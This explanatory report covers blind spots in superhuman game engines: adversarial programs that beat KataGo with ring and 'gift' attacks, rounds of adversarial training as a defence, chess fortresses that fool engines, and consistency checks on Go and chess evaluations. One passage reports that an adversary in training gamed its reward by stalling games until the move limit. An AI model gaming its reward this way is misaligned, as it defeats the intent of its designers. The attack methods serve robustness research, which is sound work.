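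White therefore has to play somewhere else first. Black uses the free turn to complete a second eye, which makes a dead group permanently safe. White's gift makes no sense even without the rule, because taking one stone back would only restore the old position, with Black to move. A person would connect the lone stone to its neighbours or leave it alone.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a sample game in which KataGo estimated its winning chance at 98 per cent by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, harmlessly, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, and from then on another such offer there would bring the adversary's whole group back to life. KataGo did so at move 344. It still seemed to be winning, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

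KataGo's network receives the superko rule as part of its input, but Wu found that changing the rule did not change the network's raw predictions for these positions. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The version of superko makes no difference in more than 99.9 per cent of positions, and the same shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the shape is harmless. The network also has an input that marks moves superko forbids on the current board, but it probably comes too late to help, because the forbidden recapture is still two moves away when KataGo offers the stones.

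The whole sequence lasts only two or three moves, so search corrects this error much more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits. Pelrine managed the attack against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512 visits, where he could set up the shapes but KataGo didn't give away the stones. He and his colleagues think KataGo must search the area enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to reach what follows. A ring attack needs no such minimum, because the less KataGo searches near the ring, the better for the attacker.

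The gift adversary was also highly specialised. It won no games against the 2022 KataGo network or the transformer engine, even when they used only four visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions it creates. More engines probably have this blind spot than the adversary can beat, because it has no way of steering the others into such positions.

Training the adversary took about 6 per cent of the computation used for its victim. During training, the adversary learned an unwanted strategy of prolonging games with repeated captures until they reached the move limit, when the computer scored the unfinished board. At one stage 59 per cent of training games ended this way. Counting those games as losses reduced the share to 22 per cent. The share fell to zero only when the researchers made the penalty worse than the heaviest possible defeat.

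### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add positions only after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of the attackers by automating both attack and defense. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained the engine until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then resumed the adversary's training against the improved engine.

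The engine played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary, a far larger share than in KataGo's own training, and the rest against itself. It used 300 visits per move. The engine learns less per game from playing the adversary than from starting at carefully chosen positions, but this method doesn't require someone who knows Go well enough to choose them.

In every round, the engine quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also stayed resistant to earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. But it rarely won every game, even against opponents that play Go very badly.

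After nine rounds, the researchers attacked the final engine with three adversaries. They continued training the adversary from the previous rounds and trained two others that had never played against the intermediate engines.

| Adversary | At 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Computation, as a share of the engine's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| final adversary from the nine rounds | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
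| fresh "atari" adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| fresh "stalling" adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

All three adversaries win by capturing rings of the engine's stones. The final adversary places a small diamond of four stones in the centre and lets the engine surround it. Earlier rounds had produced a small living group inside the ring, then a very large one, and later groups that involved repeated captures. To a Go player these are minor variations, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all, but the engine had to learn each separately. In the illustrated examples, it is usually enough to capture the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured.

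The atari adversary is named after the Go term for a stone that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many such stones on the board and encourages the engine to build its ring with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. It is normally a very strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of those points, the owner plays on the other. When the ring is short of liberties, the adversary threatens to split a joint, and the engine connects it as usual. That fills one of the ring's last liberties, so the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. The engine could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari instead.

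The stalling adversary passes for its first few turns. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which the adversary plays its first stone at move 9. Nobody knows exactly what the passing achieves. Its wins as Black depend on a KataGo setting that discourages early passes, since otherwise White could pass in reply and win on the bonus for moving second.

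Both new adversaries are nearly harmless at 4,096 visits, which is the best evidence that the nine rounds produced some general resistance. The original adversary did far better against the undefended 2022 network at that setting. The stalling adversary is especially strong evidence because it started from that original adversary, which could already beat a deep-searching engine, and its progress still levelled off.

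But levelling off doesn't prove that an attack has reached its limit. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned a version of its attack that worked against deep search. The final adversary from the nine rounds trained only against an engine searching up to 512 visits and still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues could not predict which attacks would carry over to deeper search.

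The new adversaries also did not need to search more than the engine to win. When the engine used 512 visits, the atari, stalling and gift adversaries each won 13 to 29 per cent of games without any search, and 55 to 91 per cent with 64 visits.

The defence might have done better with more computation. The adversaries in the fifth to eighth rounds trained against an engine that used at most 64 visits, and several of them played poorly against deeper search, so the engine had less to learn from those rounds. Nine successful rounds might have left fewer gaps, but training the adversaries would have taken a lot of computation.

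The repeated training also made the engine somewhat weaker in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits it was rated about 107 points below the 2022 network it came from, and lost to that network in 66 per cent of games. It remained far stronger than any person.

### Transformers and mixed networks

The transformer engine from the previous section has 16 layers and divides the board into patches of two by two points. Tseng and colleagues started with a 4-layer version and moved to larger ones as progress slowed.

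The researchers rated the vision transformer engine at 3974 when it used 65,536 visits, above the highest human rating on record. It reached ninth place on the KGS server with a faster but slightly weaker search setup. It also beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points, according to the website's page *Vision transformer*.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never played this engine, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training against the engine, the adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat it with a ring at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of his attacks on the defended engines.

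For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network in the same way. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the attack didn't depend on a peculiarity of transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which suggests that transformers may help slightly. In both engines the weakness appeared early in training and did not appear to shrink as they improved.

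This attack was less compute-efficient than the others. The extra training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the engine, but the adversary's total training took 2,632, more than four times as much as the engine's. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much compute an attacker would need if no earlier ring adversary existed.

Ju and colleagues' mixed network, ResTNet, cut the success rate of ring attacks from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent, but only in 24 games from an existing adversary, and nobody has trained a new adversary against it. Every defence in this section does well against an existing adversary. Training KataGo on ring positions reduced the original adversary's wins to zero, but retrained adversaries still beat it.

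### What the defences changed

An attacker now has to work harder. The undefended 2022 network lost 72 per cent of its games even at ten million visits. The defended KataGo networks lost 27 and 56 per cent at 65,536 visits, less than a hundredth as many. Part of that difference probably comes from the attackers' training. The original adversary had trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits, while the later ones had trained against it at not much more than a thousand.

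The computation needed for an attack rose in absolute terms but barely changed relative to the engine's own training. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original adversary took about 10 per cent of the computation used for the 2022 network. The attacks on the December 2023 and May 2024 networks took 13 and 9 per cent, and by then KataGo's total had almost doubled. These figures include all the computation inherited from earlier versions of the adversaries. Someone who starts with an existing adversary needs only the extra training, which took 293 GPU-days for the larger-ring attack.

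More search still helps the engines less than it should. Increasing the May 2024 network's search sixteenfold, from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, lowered the adversary's win rate only from 75 to 56 per cent. To beat the strongest adversaries, the defended engines need more extra search than they would need to beat a copy of themselves, even though those adversaries are far weaker at ordinary Go.

Stopping a known attack, on the other hand, takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the engine took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues see some hope in this. If researchers could generate varied attacks with less compute, an engine might train on enough of them that attackers could find no new ones that work.

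Whether that would work depends on how many variations an engine has to see before it can handle the rest. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that there are too many variations for hand-made examples to cover. He said that such examples can correct most cases, but the network will still fail on some combination.

The nine rounds support him so far, because each new variation beat an engine that had learned to stop all the previous ones. Different defences also appear to leave some of the same weaknesses. The final adversary from the nine rounds beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 66 per cent of games at 256 visits and 36 per cent at 4,096, although it had never trained against that network.

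Even if each repair takes little effort, an engine stays vulnerable until its defender has covered every variation of the attack. Two of the alternatives that Tseng and colleagues suggest are to train an engine against a varied population of opponents, as some programs for other games do, and to let it keep learning while someone attacks it. The second approach would stop attackers from practising against a frozen opponent, but no one has yet shown that it works against ring attacks.

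### KataGo in 2026

In May 2024 the KataGo project began releasing larger convolutional networks than the ones Tseng and colleagues attacked. The researchers did not test the larger networks because their modified version of KataGo could not run them without more engineering work.

KataGo moved to transformers two years later. Version 1.16.5, released on 25 May 2026, included experimental support for training transformers, but the engine could not yet use them. By early August, AI Sensei had switched its servers to KataGo's strongest transformer network, keeping the same amount of search at every quality level. Later that month, KaTrain, a program for studying Go with KataGo, was shipping with KataGo version 1.18.1.

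KataGo's developers describe the new networks as generally much stronger than the convolutional ones for the same computation. An earlier 8-layer transformer from Tseng and colleagues ended up slightly weaker than a convolutional network with a fifth as many parameters. The 2026 networks are evidently much better designed or trained, so the older engine's 78 per cent loss rate doesn't show how often they would lose.

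The ring positions remain the main defence that KataGo's developers have described. In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". The figure of a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games dates from 2023 and may have changed since.

Nobody appears to have published results from training an adversary against the transformer networks of 2026, or against the larger convolutional networks before them. AI Sensei reported fewer misreadings in ordinary analysis, and Shin Jin-seo did not try the known tricks in his match. The old ring attacks probably fail against the new networks in most cases, since KataGo has trained on many examples of them. A retrained adversary would probably still find a version that works against modest search, as retrained adversaries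 did against every defended engine that Tseng and colleagues tested. It is unclear how well that version would work against deeper search. Finding out would require adapting the attack software to the new networks and then resuming the training of an existing adversary.

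## Chess fortresses and blocked positions

Chess engines also misjudge some positions that an ordinary club player finds easy. The best-known examples are fortresses, in which the side with more material can't break through. An engine may report an overwhelming advantage for a side that can never win.

### A simple fortress and Penrose's position

To win at chess, a player must attack the enemy king so that it can't escape. A bishop moves diagonally, so it always stays on squares of one colour. A pawn moves straight ahead, can't pass a piece in front of it, and captures only diagonally. The game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, or if each side makes fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

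*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple fortress. Each side has a king and three pawns, and White also has a bishop. The pawns stand head to head in three pairs, so none can advance. Black's pawns are all on dark squares and White's bishop moves on light squares, so the bishop can never capture them. White's king can approach, but Black's pawns form a chain in which each protects the next, and Black's king guards the pawn at the base. Black only needs to move the king back and forth. In two other versions, White has four or nine bishops, all on light squares. If a bishop counts as three pawns, White's advantage grows from 3 pawns to 27, but every version is a draw.

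In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a more elaborate fortress by the mathematician Roger Penrose. White has a king and four pawns against Black's king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black's queen and rooks are trapped behind locked pawns at the edge of the board, so only the bishops can move, and all three are on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares, where no bishop can attack it. White must not capture either rook or advance the pawn that shuts in Black's king.

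Engines of the time reported a decisive advantage for Black. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) gives scores of 31.72 pawns from Fritz 13 and 24.91 from Houdini 5.01. Stockfish 8 put the advantage at 28 pawns after five minutes, according to Doggers's *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* The engines had done little more than count the pieces, since Black is 29 pawns ahead by the traditional values of nine pawns for a queen, five for a rook and three for a bishop.

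Penrose has suggested that the human brain relies on quantum effects and can solve problems that ordinary computers cannot. His chess position is weak evidence for this. When ChessBase removed two of the three bishops, Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds. In the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, a user reported the same result with the engine Komodo. Zahavy and colleagues later trained a version of AlphaZero that evaluated the full position correctly, and they stress that nothing about such positions is impossible to compute.

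### Why the score stays high

In a fortress, the stronger side still has all its extra material at the end of nearly every line that an alpha-beta search examines, so the score stays high. A person notices that no sequence of moves can make progress, but a conventional engine cannot represent that fact and has to find the draw by searching.

The fifty-move rule takes effect only after 100 plies (a ply is one move by one player), but Houdini searched Penrose's position to a depth of only 34. A search could find the draw sooner through repetition, but Black can avoid repeating a position for a long time by moving the bishops. Penrose's position has 26 free dark squares, so there are up to 2,600 ways to place three bishops but only 26 ways to place one. This difference is probably why the engines recognised the draw when Black had a single bishop. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the size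 of the material advantage matters too. In one variation, adding a single black pawn made an online version of Stockfish misjudge the draw. An extra pawn also gives Black more moves that restart the fifty-move count, so either explanation could be right.

An engine can also give a position a high score and still fail to make progress. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) describes an extreme case in Rybka 2.1c, the top-rated engine of 2006. With a king and rook against a lone king, which is an easy win, Rybka gave every winning position the same score of 4.92 once it searched four plies or more, so the scores did not favor moves that brought checkmate closer. It failed to win 19 of 100 games within the fifty-move limit when it searched ten plies, but won every game with a two-ply search, where the scores still varied. Later versions of Rybka did not have this problem.

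Modern evaluations adjust a piece's value to its position. Tang and colleagues trained a network to predict how much removing a given piece would change Stockfish 17's score. The network's estimate was about 4.5 pawns for a bishop stuck behind enemy pawns and 9.5 for a bishop on the same square with an open diagonal. But even a heavily reduced value is too high for a piece that can never affect the result, and several such values can still add up to a winning score.

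In the self-play games that train AlphaZero-style engines, a side with a material advantage as large as the one in Penrose's position almost always wins. The position is a draw, but the value network of a small AlphaZero version trained by Zahavy and colleagues estimated a win for White. After searching, the program predicted that White would lose.

### The horizon effect and pruning

Fortresses are one case of the horizon effect, in which an engine misjudges a position because the decisive event lies beyond the depth of its search. Vladimir Kramnik encountered this effect in the 2004 world championship match against Peter Leko. His engine had evaluated an opening line he was preparing as winning for him, but Leko let his own engine search more deeply and discovered that he would checkmate Kramnik first. Current engines solve that position easily.

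The effect is worse when the losing side can delay the outcome. Zahavy and colleagues give a position in which White has a forced checkmate but Black has many moves that postpone it. A person can tell that none of these moves prevents the checkmate, but most engines have to search them all.

Pruning can also hide a move that the search would otherwise find. To save time, an engine normally calculates an exact score only for the leading move and checks that the others are no better, often at reduced depth. Guid and Bratko studied a position that looks like a fortress but that White can win by sacrificing two of three remaining pawns. Under its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at a depth of 30 plies. When they made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, it ranked the sacrifice first from 17 plies onward.

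Another common shortcut, null-move pruning, assumes that the player to move always has a move at least as good as passing. Before searching a position fully, the engine runs a shallow search in which that player passes, although the rules of chess forbid it. If the player would still be doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine drops that line. This usually works because the assumption is nearly always true.

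Null-move pruning assumes that making a move is better than passing. This assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. Some apparent fortresses collapse because the defender runs out of safe moves, and null-move pruning can make an engine miss the only winning plan. Engines therefore commonly switch it off when the player to move has only a king and pawns.

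Even with that precaution, engines fail to solve some zugzwang positions. In a 1916 study by Alexey Troitsky, White has five bishops, all on dark squares, against a king and one pawn. White must use zugzwang to force the pawn down the board until it blocks its own king's escape. Zahavy and colleagues report that engines miss the win. Null-move pruning is an unlikely cause, since Black has only a king and a pawn. The length of the winning sequence is a more likely one.

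### Detecting fortresses

Guid and Bratko proposed using the engine's scores to detect a fortress. In a winning position, the score normally rises as the search deepens and gets closer to the win. In a fortress, it should level off, and several moves should have almost the same score because none of them makes progress.

In a test on twelve fortresses from an endgame manual, at search depths of 2 to 20 plies, Rybka's and Houdini 1.5a's scores for every position stayed practically constant beyond a certain depth. A well-known fortress from a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai showed this especially clearly. Hazai, who was losing, offered his queen, and Petrosian took it. Hazai then locked the board with pawns and drew. Rybka scored the final position between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns in Petrosian's favor at every depth.

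Testing the method on twelve known fortresses doesn't measure how often it gives false alarms. Guid and Bratko give one example of a false alarm, a pawn sacrifice where the scores of the leading moves were also flat up to 20 plies, although White could win. As a further check, they suggest calculating exact scores for all legal moves and looking for a move whose score keeps rising, even if it starts well below the others. For the pawn sacrifice, this took less than ten seconds to a depth of 12 plies on a computer of the time.

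Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, suggested much the same method to a colleague from that project. In an email published in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* (Friedel, 2017), he wrote that he thought nobody had tried it. Guid and Bratko had published their experiment five years earlier, but engine developers had evidently not adopted the method widely.

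Crystal, an engine derived from Stockfish, includes code to detect fortresses. Its developer, Joseph Ellis, also made its pruning less aggressive. The table gives its results on 53 test positions that Zahavy and colleagues assembled from Penrose's position, variations on it, and other fortresses and blocked positions. Some variations are wins or losses, so an engine can't do well by evaluating every position as a draw. An engine solves a position if its evaluation after searching is close to the true result, and it does not have to choose a move.

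| Program | Solved with about 2 minutes | Solved with about 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero, one player | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Varied team, main player alone | 40.9% | 50.3% |
| Varied team, one player selected | 41.5% | 49.7% |
| Varied team, any player correct | 43.4% | 54.7% |

Crystal's changes helped most when time was short. With 20 minutes, it solved only about one more position than Stockfish 15 and still failed on more than 40 per cent of the set.

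### Fortresses and neural engines

Hedinn Steingrimsson, another grandmaster, tested Leela's networks on fortresses in 2021. He altered known examples by adding or removing pieces. Fortresses make good tests because people can often work out the right answer by reasoning, whereas most positions require indirect checks, such as comparing mirrored boards. The best Leela network did not solve all his positions, even after a million steps of search.

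According to Zahavy and colleagues, Steingrimsson found that in many positions Leela did not search the correct move enough, and that in others it chose the right move but misjudged the resulting position. Its results improved when he considered several of its top moves instead of one and guided it through successive stages of a solution. He proposed training a varied group of engines, reasoning that some might solve positions that others missed.

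Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that share one neural network, which receives an extra input identifying the player. The main player is rewarded only for game results. The other nine are also rewarded for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. This extra reward falls to zero once the placements are different enough. The team trains on the same total number of games as a single AlphaZero, so each player gets only a share of them.

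With the longer search, at least one of the ten players solved 29 of the 53 positions, including two notoriously difficult Penrose positions, compared with 24 for the single AlphaZero. But the team can achieve this score only if someone already knows which player is right. When the researchers selected a player by comparing the search results, the team did no better than its main player alone. Any practical gain on these positions therefore came from training the players together, and that gain is uncertain because the researchers trained only one team at full scale.

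Training directly on fortresses had a much larger effect. A smaller AlphaZero solved 3.6 per cent of the set. After the researchers started half its self-play games from test positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96.2 per cent. When they also started some of these games partway through the fifty-move count, it solved every position, probably because more games reached the fifty-move limit.

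AlphaZero's training carried over well to similar positions but poorly to a new kind. When Zahavy and colleagues held out 17 random positions and trained it on the other 36, it solved 15 of the 17. When they held out Penrose's original position and all its variations, it solved only 2 of 17. KataGo's training on rings had a similar limit.

### Current engines

The 2017 scores are poor evidence of how engines perform now, because they predate Stockfish's neural network. Stockfish 15 solved many more of the test positions than Stockfish 8, though still little more than half.

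Engines still had this weakness in April 2025, as a game between Stockfish and Leela shows. Stockfish evaluated its position as practically a certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress that Stockfish's queen and rooks could not enter. The Spectator notes that people can readily see this, but Stockfish had not foreseen it. Stockfish still won the match.

The Stockfish 17.1 release notes do not mention fortresses. Nobody appears to have published results on Penrose's position for Stockfish 18 or 19, or for a 2026 Leela network. Stockfish 19 may evaluate fortresses somewhat more like Leela because of its training data. Current engines probably handle many of the older examples but still misjudge some fortresses.

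Developers have little incentive to fix the rest. Quality Chess' *Chasing the unachievable* argues that checking every position for a fortress would slow the search. A quick test to decide when to run the check would miss many fortresses or trigger it too often, and a more careful test would also take time. A commenter on *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a LessWrong post, believes that developers could easily build a slightly weaker Stockfish that recognises fortresses.

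Better handling of fortresses could raise an engine's rating only slightly. If it saved half a point in one game in 1,000, the engine would gain about a third of an Elo point against equal opponents. Even a small loss of speed could cancel that out.

### Wrong scores, wrong moves and real games

In many fortresses the wrong score does no harm. An engine playing White in Penrose's position scores its position as losing but still holds the draw, because it avoids the few moves that lose. Friedel describes the same thing in a 1979 game between the British master David Levy and the program CHESS 4.8, in which Levy had a queen against a pawn close to promotion. The program evaluated its position as lost but defended perfectly.

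The stronger side may not lose anything either, since it can move its pieces around until the fifty-move rule ends the game. It runs a risk only if it gives something up to avoid the draw. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) reports that some programs at low skill settings did this in Penrose's position. They avoided repeating moves, gave away their bishops one by one, and let White promote a pawn and win, though White needed trickery and a great deal of patience.

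A wrong score matters more before the fortress exists, when the engine can still build or prevent it. In a 1912 study by W. E. Rudolph, White is far behind in material and can draw only by sacrificing a bishop and then locking the board with pawns. Friedel reported in 2017 that engines playing White chose another move and lost. In the Petrosian–Hazai game, the engines that Guid and Bratko consulted in 2012 all chose to take the queen, which turns a win into a draw.

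Chess players have exploited this weakness by keeping positions closed, a style called anti-computer play. In 2002 the grandmaster Ilya Smirin seemed to be in trouble against the engine HIARCS. He let it have a dangerous advanced pawn in order to close the position, and drew. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine. According to Zahavy and colleagues, he closed the position and offered sacrifices until Rybka pressed too hard for a win and lost. He later used similar tactics to draw with Mittens, a Chess.com bot.

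Such results became rarer as engines improved. The human player has to survive long enough to close the position, and a strong engine usually wins material or opens lines before then. Even a successful fortress normally secures only a draw, but Nakamura won because Rybka overreached.

People misjudge fortresses too. In a 1959 game, the American master Norman Whitaker gave up a rook to reach a position he announced was a drawn fortress. Endgame tablebases, which contain the exact result of every position with very few pieces, later showed that his opponent could have forced a win in 19 moves. In 2006, Illescas composed a fortress study that he believed White could draw, but he later found a reply for Black that refuted it. People easily recognise a completely locked position such as Penrose's, but when a fortress depends on exact calculation, they can be confident and still as wrong as an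 engine.

The weakness also affects people who use engines for analysis. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and can consult an engine. They can miss a real win if they choose a plan because the engine wrongly scores it as winning. Guid and Bratko advise these players to distrust a high score that stops rising as the search deepens.

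## Equivalent positions that receive different evaluations

People can work out the true result of a locked fortress and see that an engine evaluates it wrongly, but they can't check a superhuman engine's evaluation of most positions because the engine evaluates them better than people do. They can still find errors by changing a position in a way that cannot affect its value. If the engine's evaluation changes, at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

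*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method for finding inconsistent evaluations. The tester chooses a relation P between positions and a relation Q between their true values, such that P always implies Q. In the simplest case, P means "one position is the mirror image of the other" and Q means "the values are equal". If two positions satisfy P but the program's evaluations of them violate Q, at least one of the evaluations is wrong. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose output is hard to check directly.

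### Adding meaningless stones in Go

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added either one stone or one of each colour to Go positions, without changing the outcome or whose turn it was. A stone deep inside territory that one side already controls usually achieves nothing, and people can see this quickly.

The researchers used KataGo with 800 visits per move as an examiner to find such stones automatically. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimated winning chance by at most 10 percentage points and stood on a point that one side almost certainly owned. The extra stones could also make the examiner's estimates wrong, so the researchers made its search include the move it had preferred in the original position.

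The researchers looked for two kinds of error. In the first, the engine's estimate agrees with the examiner's before the change but is at least 50 points off afterwards. In the second, the engine chooses a sound move before the change but afterwards chooses one that lowers its winning chance by at least 50 points. The original move must still work in the altered position, and the new move must also be bad in the original position, so that a person can compare the two.

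One example comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. KataGo, playing Black with 50 visits, correctly chose E1, which kills a group of white stones. The researchers then added stones at B19 and P1, on opposite edges of the board. KataGo switched to E11, which saves four black stones but gives up far more territory. Its policy network had given E1 such a low probability that a 50-visit search was too short to reveal how good the move was.

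### Finding the positions efficiently

An average game yields about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to search one by one. The researchers therefore worked backwards from the end of each game. If a stone would gain something late, it would usually have gained something earlier too, so the program rarely had to test that point again.

A simple inequality saves even more time. Let V be the examiner's estimate and v the tested engine's, for an original position s and an altered position s′. A successful attack on the evaluation needs |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5 and |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1. Together these imply

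|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.4

The examiner has already evaluated s, so the program only has to run the tested engine on s′. This rules out more than 99 per cent of candidates before the examiner has to search them. A similar shortcut works for moves. To find wrong moves by KataGo without search, the program ran KataGo on about 128,000 positions per game but the examiner on only 666, which made the method about 155 times faster than brute force.

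### How often the engines failed

The main test used 99 games, some played by versions of AlphaGo and others by leading professionals. The table shows the share of games in which the method found at least one failure by adding up to two stones. All four engines played without search.

| Engine | Estimate off by 50 points | Estimate off by 70 points | Move costing 50 points | Move costing 70 points |
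|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

These percentages are shares of games, not of positions. Each game has hundreds of thousands of candidate positions, so an engine can fail in nearly every game while evaluating the great majority of altered positions correctly.

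KataGo was by far the strongest of the four and won more than 99 per cent of its games against Leela Zero at 800 visits each. It was also the hardest to trick into a wrong move, but its evaluations were easier to disturb than Leela Zero's. Failures were rarer in games between very unequal players, such as AlphaGo's games against human champions, probably because the winner was too obvious for a small change to matter.

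Search made a large difference. Lan and colleagues tested this with KataGo on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's games, using the 50-point threshold.

| KataGo's visits | False estimate, up to two stones | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The researchers regard 50 visits as superhuman because DeepMind's MuZero reached that level with 50. This is doubtful for KataGo, whose 2022 network needed about 128 visits to surpass the best human players. The paper includes one example of a wrong move by an engine using 100 visits but gives no success rates above 50 visits. It therefore shows that a little search doesn't remove the networks' weakness, but not that the weakness persists at clearly superhuman settings.

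Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked 100 random examples. They soon agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them, and reached the same conclusion about the rest after longer discussion. They recognised every wrong move the engine made without search as one that turned a win into a loss, but could confirm only 70 per cent of those it made with search, because search tends to remove the obvious mistakes and leave subtler ones. The players also saw the engine's original, correct move, and comparing two moves is easier than finding the right one alone.

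The method also works when a weaker program replaces the human judges. In NoGo, a relative of Go that forbids captures, the researchers tested a network that had beaten a traditional search program in all 1,000 games. In 10 of 20 further games, they found an altered position where the network made a serious mistake that the weaker program could identify.

### The move-history objection

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives recent moves as well as the board, so adding a stone makes the input look as if KataGo had wasted its previous turn. They also point out that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

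This is a strong argument against treating the method as an attack. The adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained have to reach every position by legal play, while Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't steer an engine into the positions they find. The method is more defensible as a test of understanding. The order of earlier moves affects the value of a Go position only through the rule against recreating old positions, so an engine that changes its evaluation because of an unusual move history is still making an error.

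The move history explains some of the failures. When the researchers changed the record in the E1 example so that White's last move was at E3, KataGo's network found E1 even without search. They then averaged the network's move probabilities over two versions of the history that ended with different moves. This cut the one-stone attack's success rate from 84 to 58 per cent, but the two-stone attack's only from 100 to 89 per cent.

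### Consistency checks on Leela

The rules of chess guarantee that some changes to a position leave its value the same, so no one has to judge whether the value has changed. Fluri and colleagues applied four tests to Leela, which evaluates a position on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

- **Board transformations.** Only pawns and castling, a special joint move of king and rook, depend on the direction of the board. Without either, a position keeps its value when the tester rotates or reflects it.
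- **Position mirroring.** White and Black exchange their entire set-ups. The player who now has the better side should receive the evaluation that the other player had before.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value.
- **Recommended moves.** If the engine's preferred move really is the best, the evaluation should stay about the same after it. A small change is legitimate, because the result becomes more certain as the game goes on.

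The researchers took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games for three of the checks. The board transformations used positions without pawns. These are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random, giving each side the same four pieces, including the king. Leela used 400 visits.

| Check | Difference above 0.05 | above 0.25 | above 0.5 | above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
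| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Leela was consistent in the great majority of cases, but for about 120 of the 400,000 recommended moves, its evaluations differed by at least 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. The figures for board transformations look worse partly because each is the largest difference among several versions of the same board.

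One pair comes from a master game with Black to move. Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0 per cent, because White could now force checkmate. The two evaluations can't both be right, and the first was wrong. A likely reason is that Leela had divided its first 400 visits among many moves, whereas after the rook move it could use all 400 on White's replies.

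### The effect of more search

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Without search, 32.9 per cent of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.1, compared with 2.6 per cent at 400 visits and 0.5 per cent at 3,200. From 400 to 3,200 visits, failures became between 3 and 6.6 times rarer, depending on how large a change counted as a failure. Each doubling of the search removed roughly 30 to 47 per cent of them.

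Searching deliberately for failures finds more of them than random sampling does. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions that produce the largest differences in evaluation, exchanges pieces between them and makes small random changes. With Leela at 1,600 visits, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the positions this produced, compared with 0.05 per cent of random ones.

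A chess player who commented on the team's LessWrong post, also titled *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, doubted that Leela was superhuman with so little search. One of the researchers cited rough ratings of 3000 for a 2021 version at 100 visits and 3300 at 1,000, and the player then agreed that several hundred visits were almost certainly enough for superhuman play. The player had also found that in one mirrored pair, Leela found the winning move on both boards after about 12,000 visits, a few seconds' search on a home computer. So some of these errors disappear at the settings people normally use for analysis.

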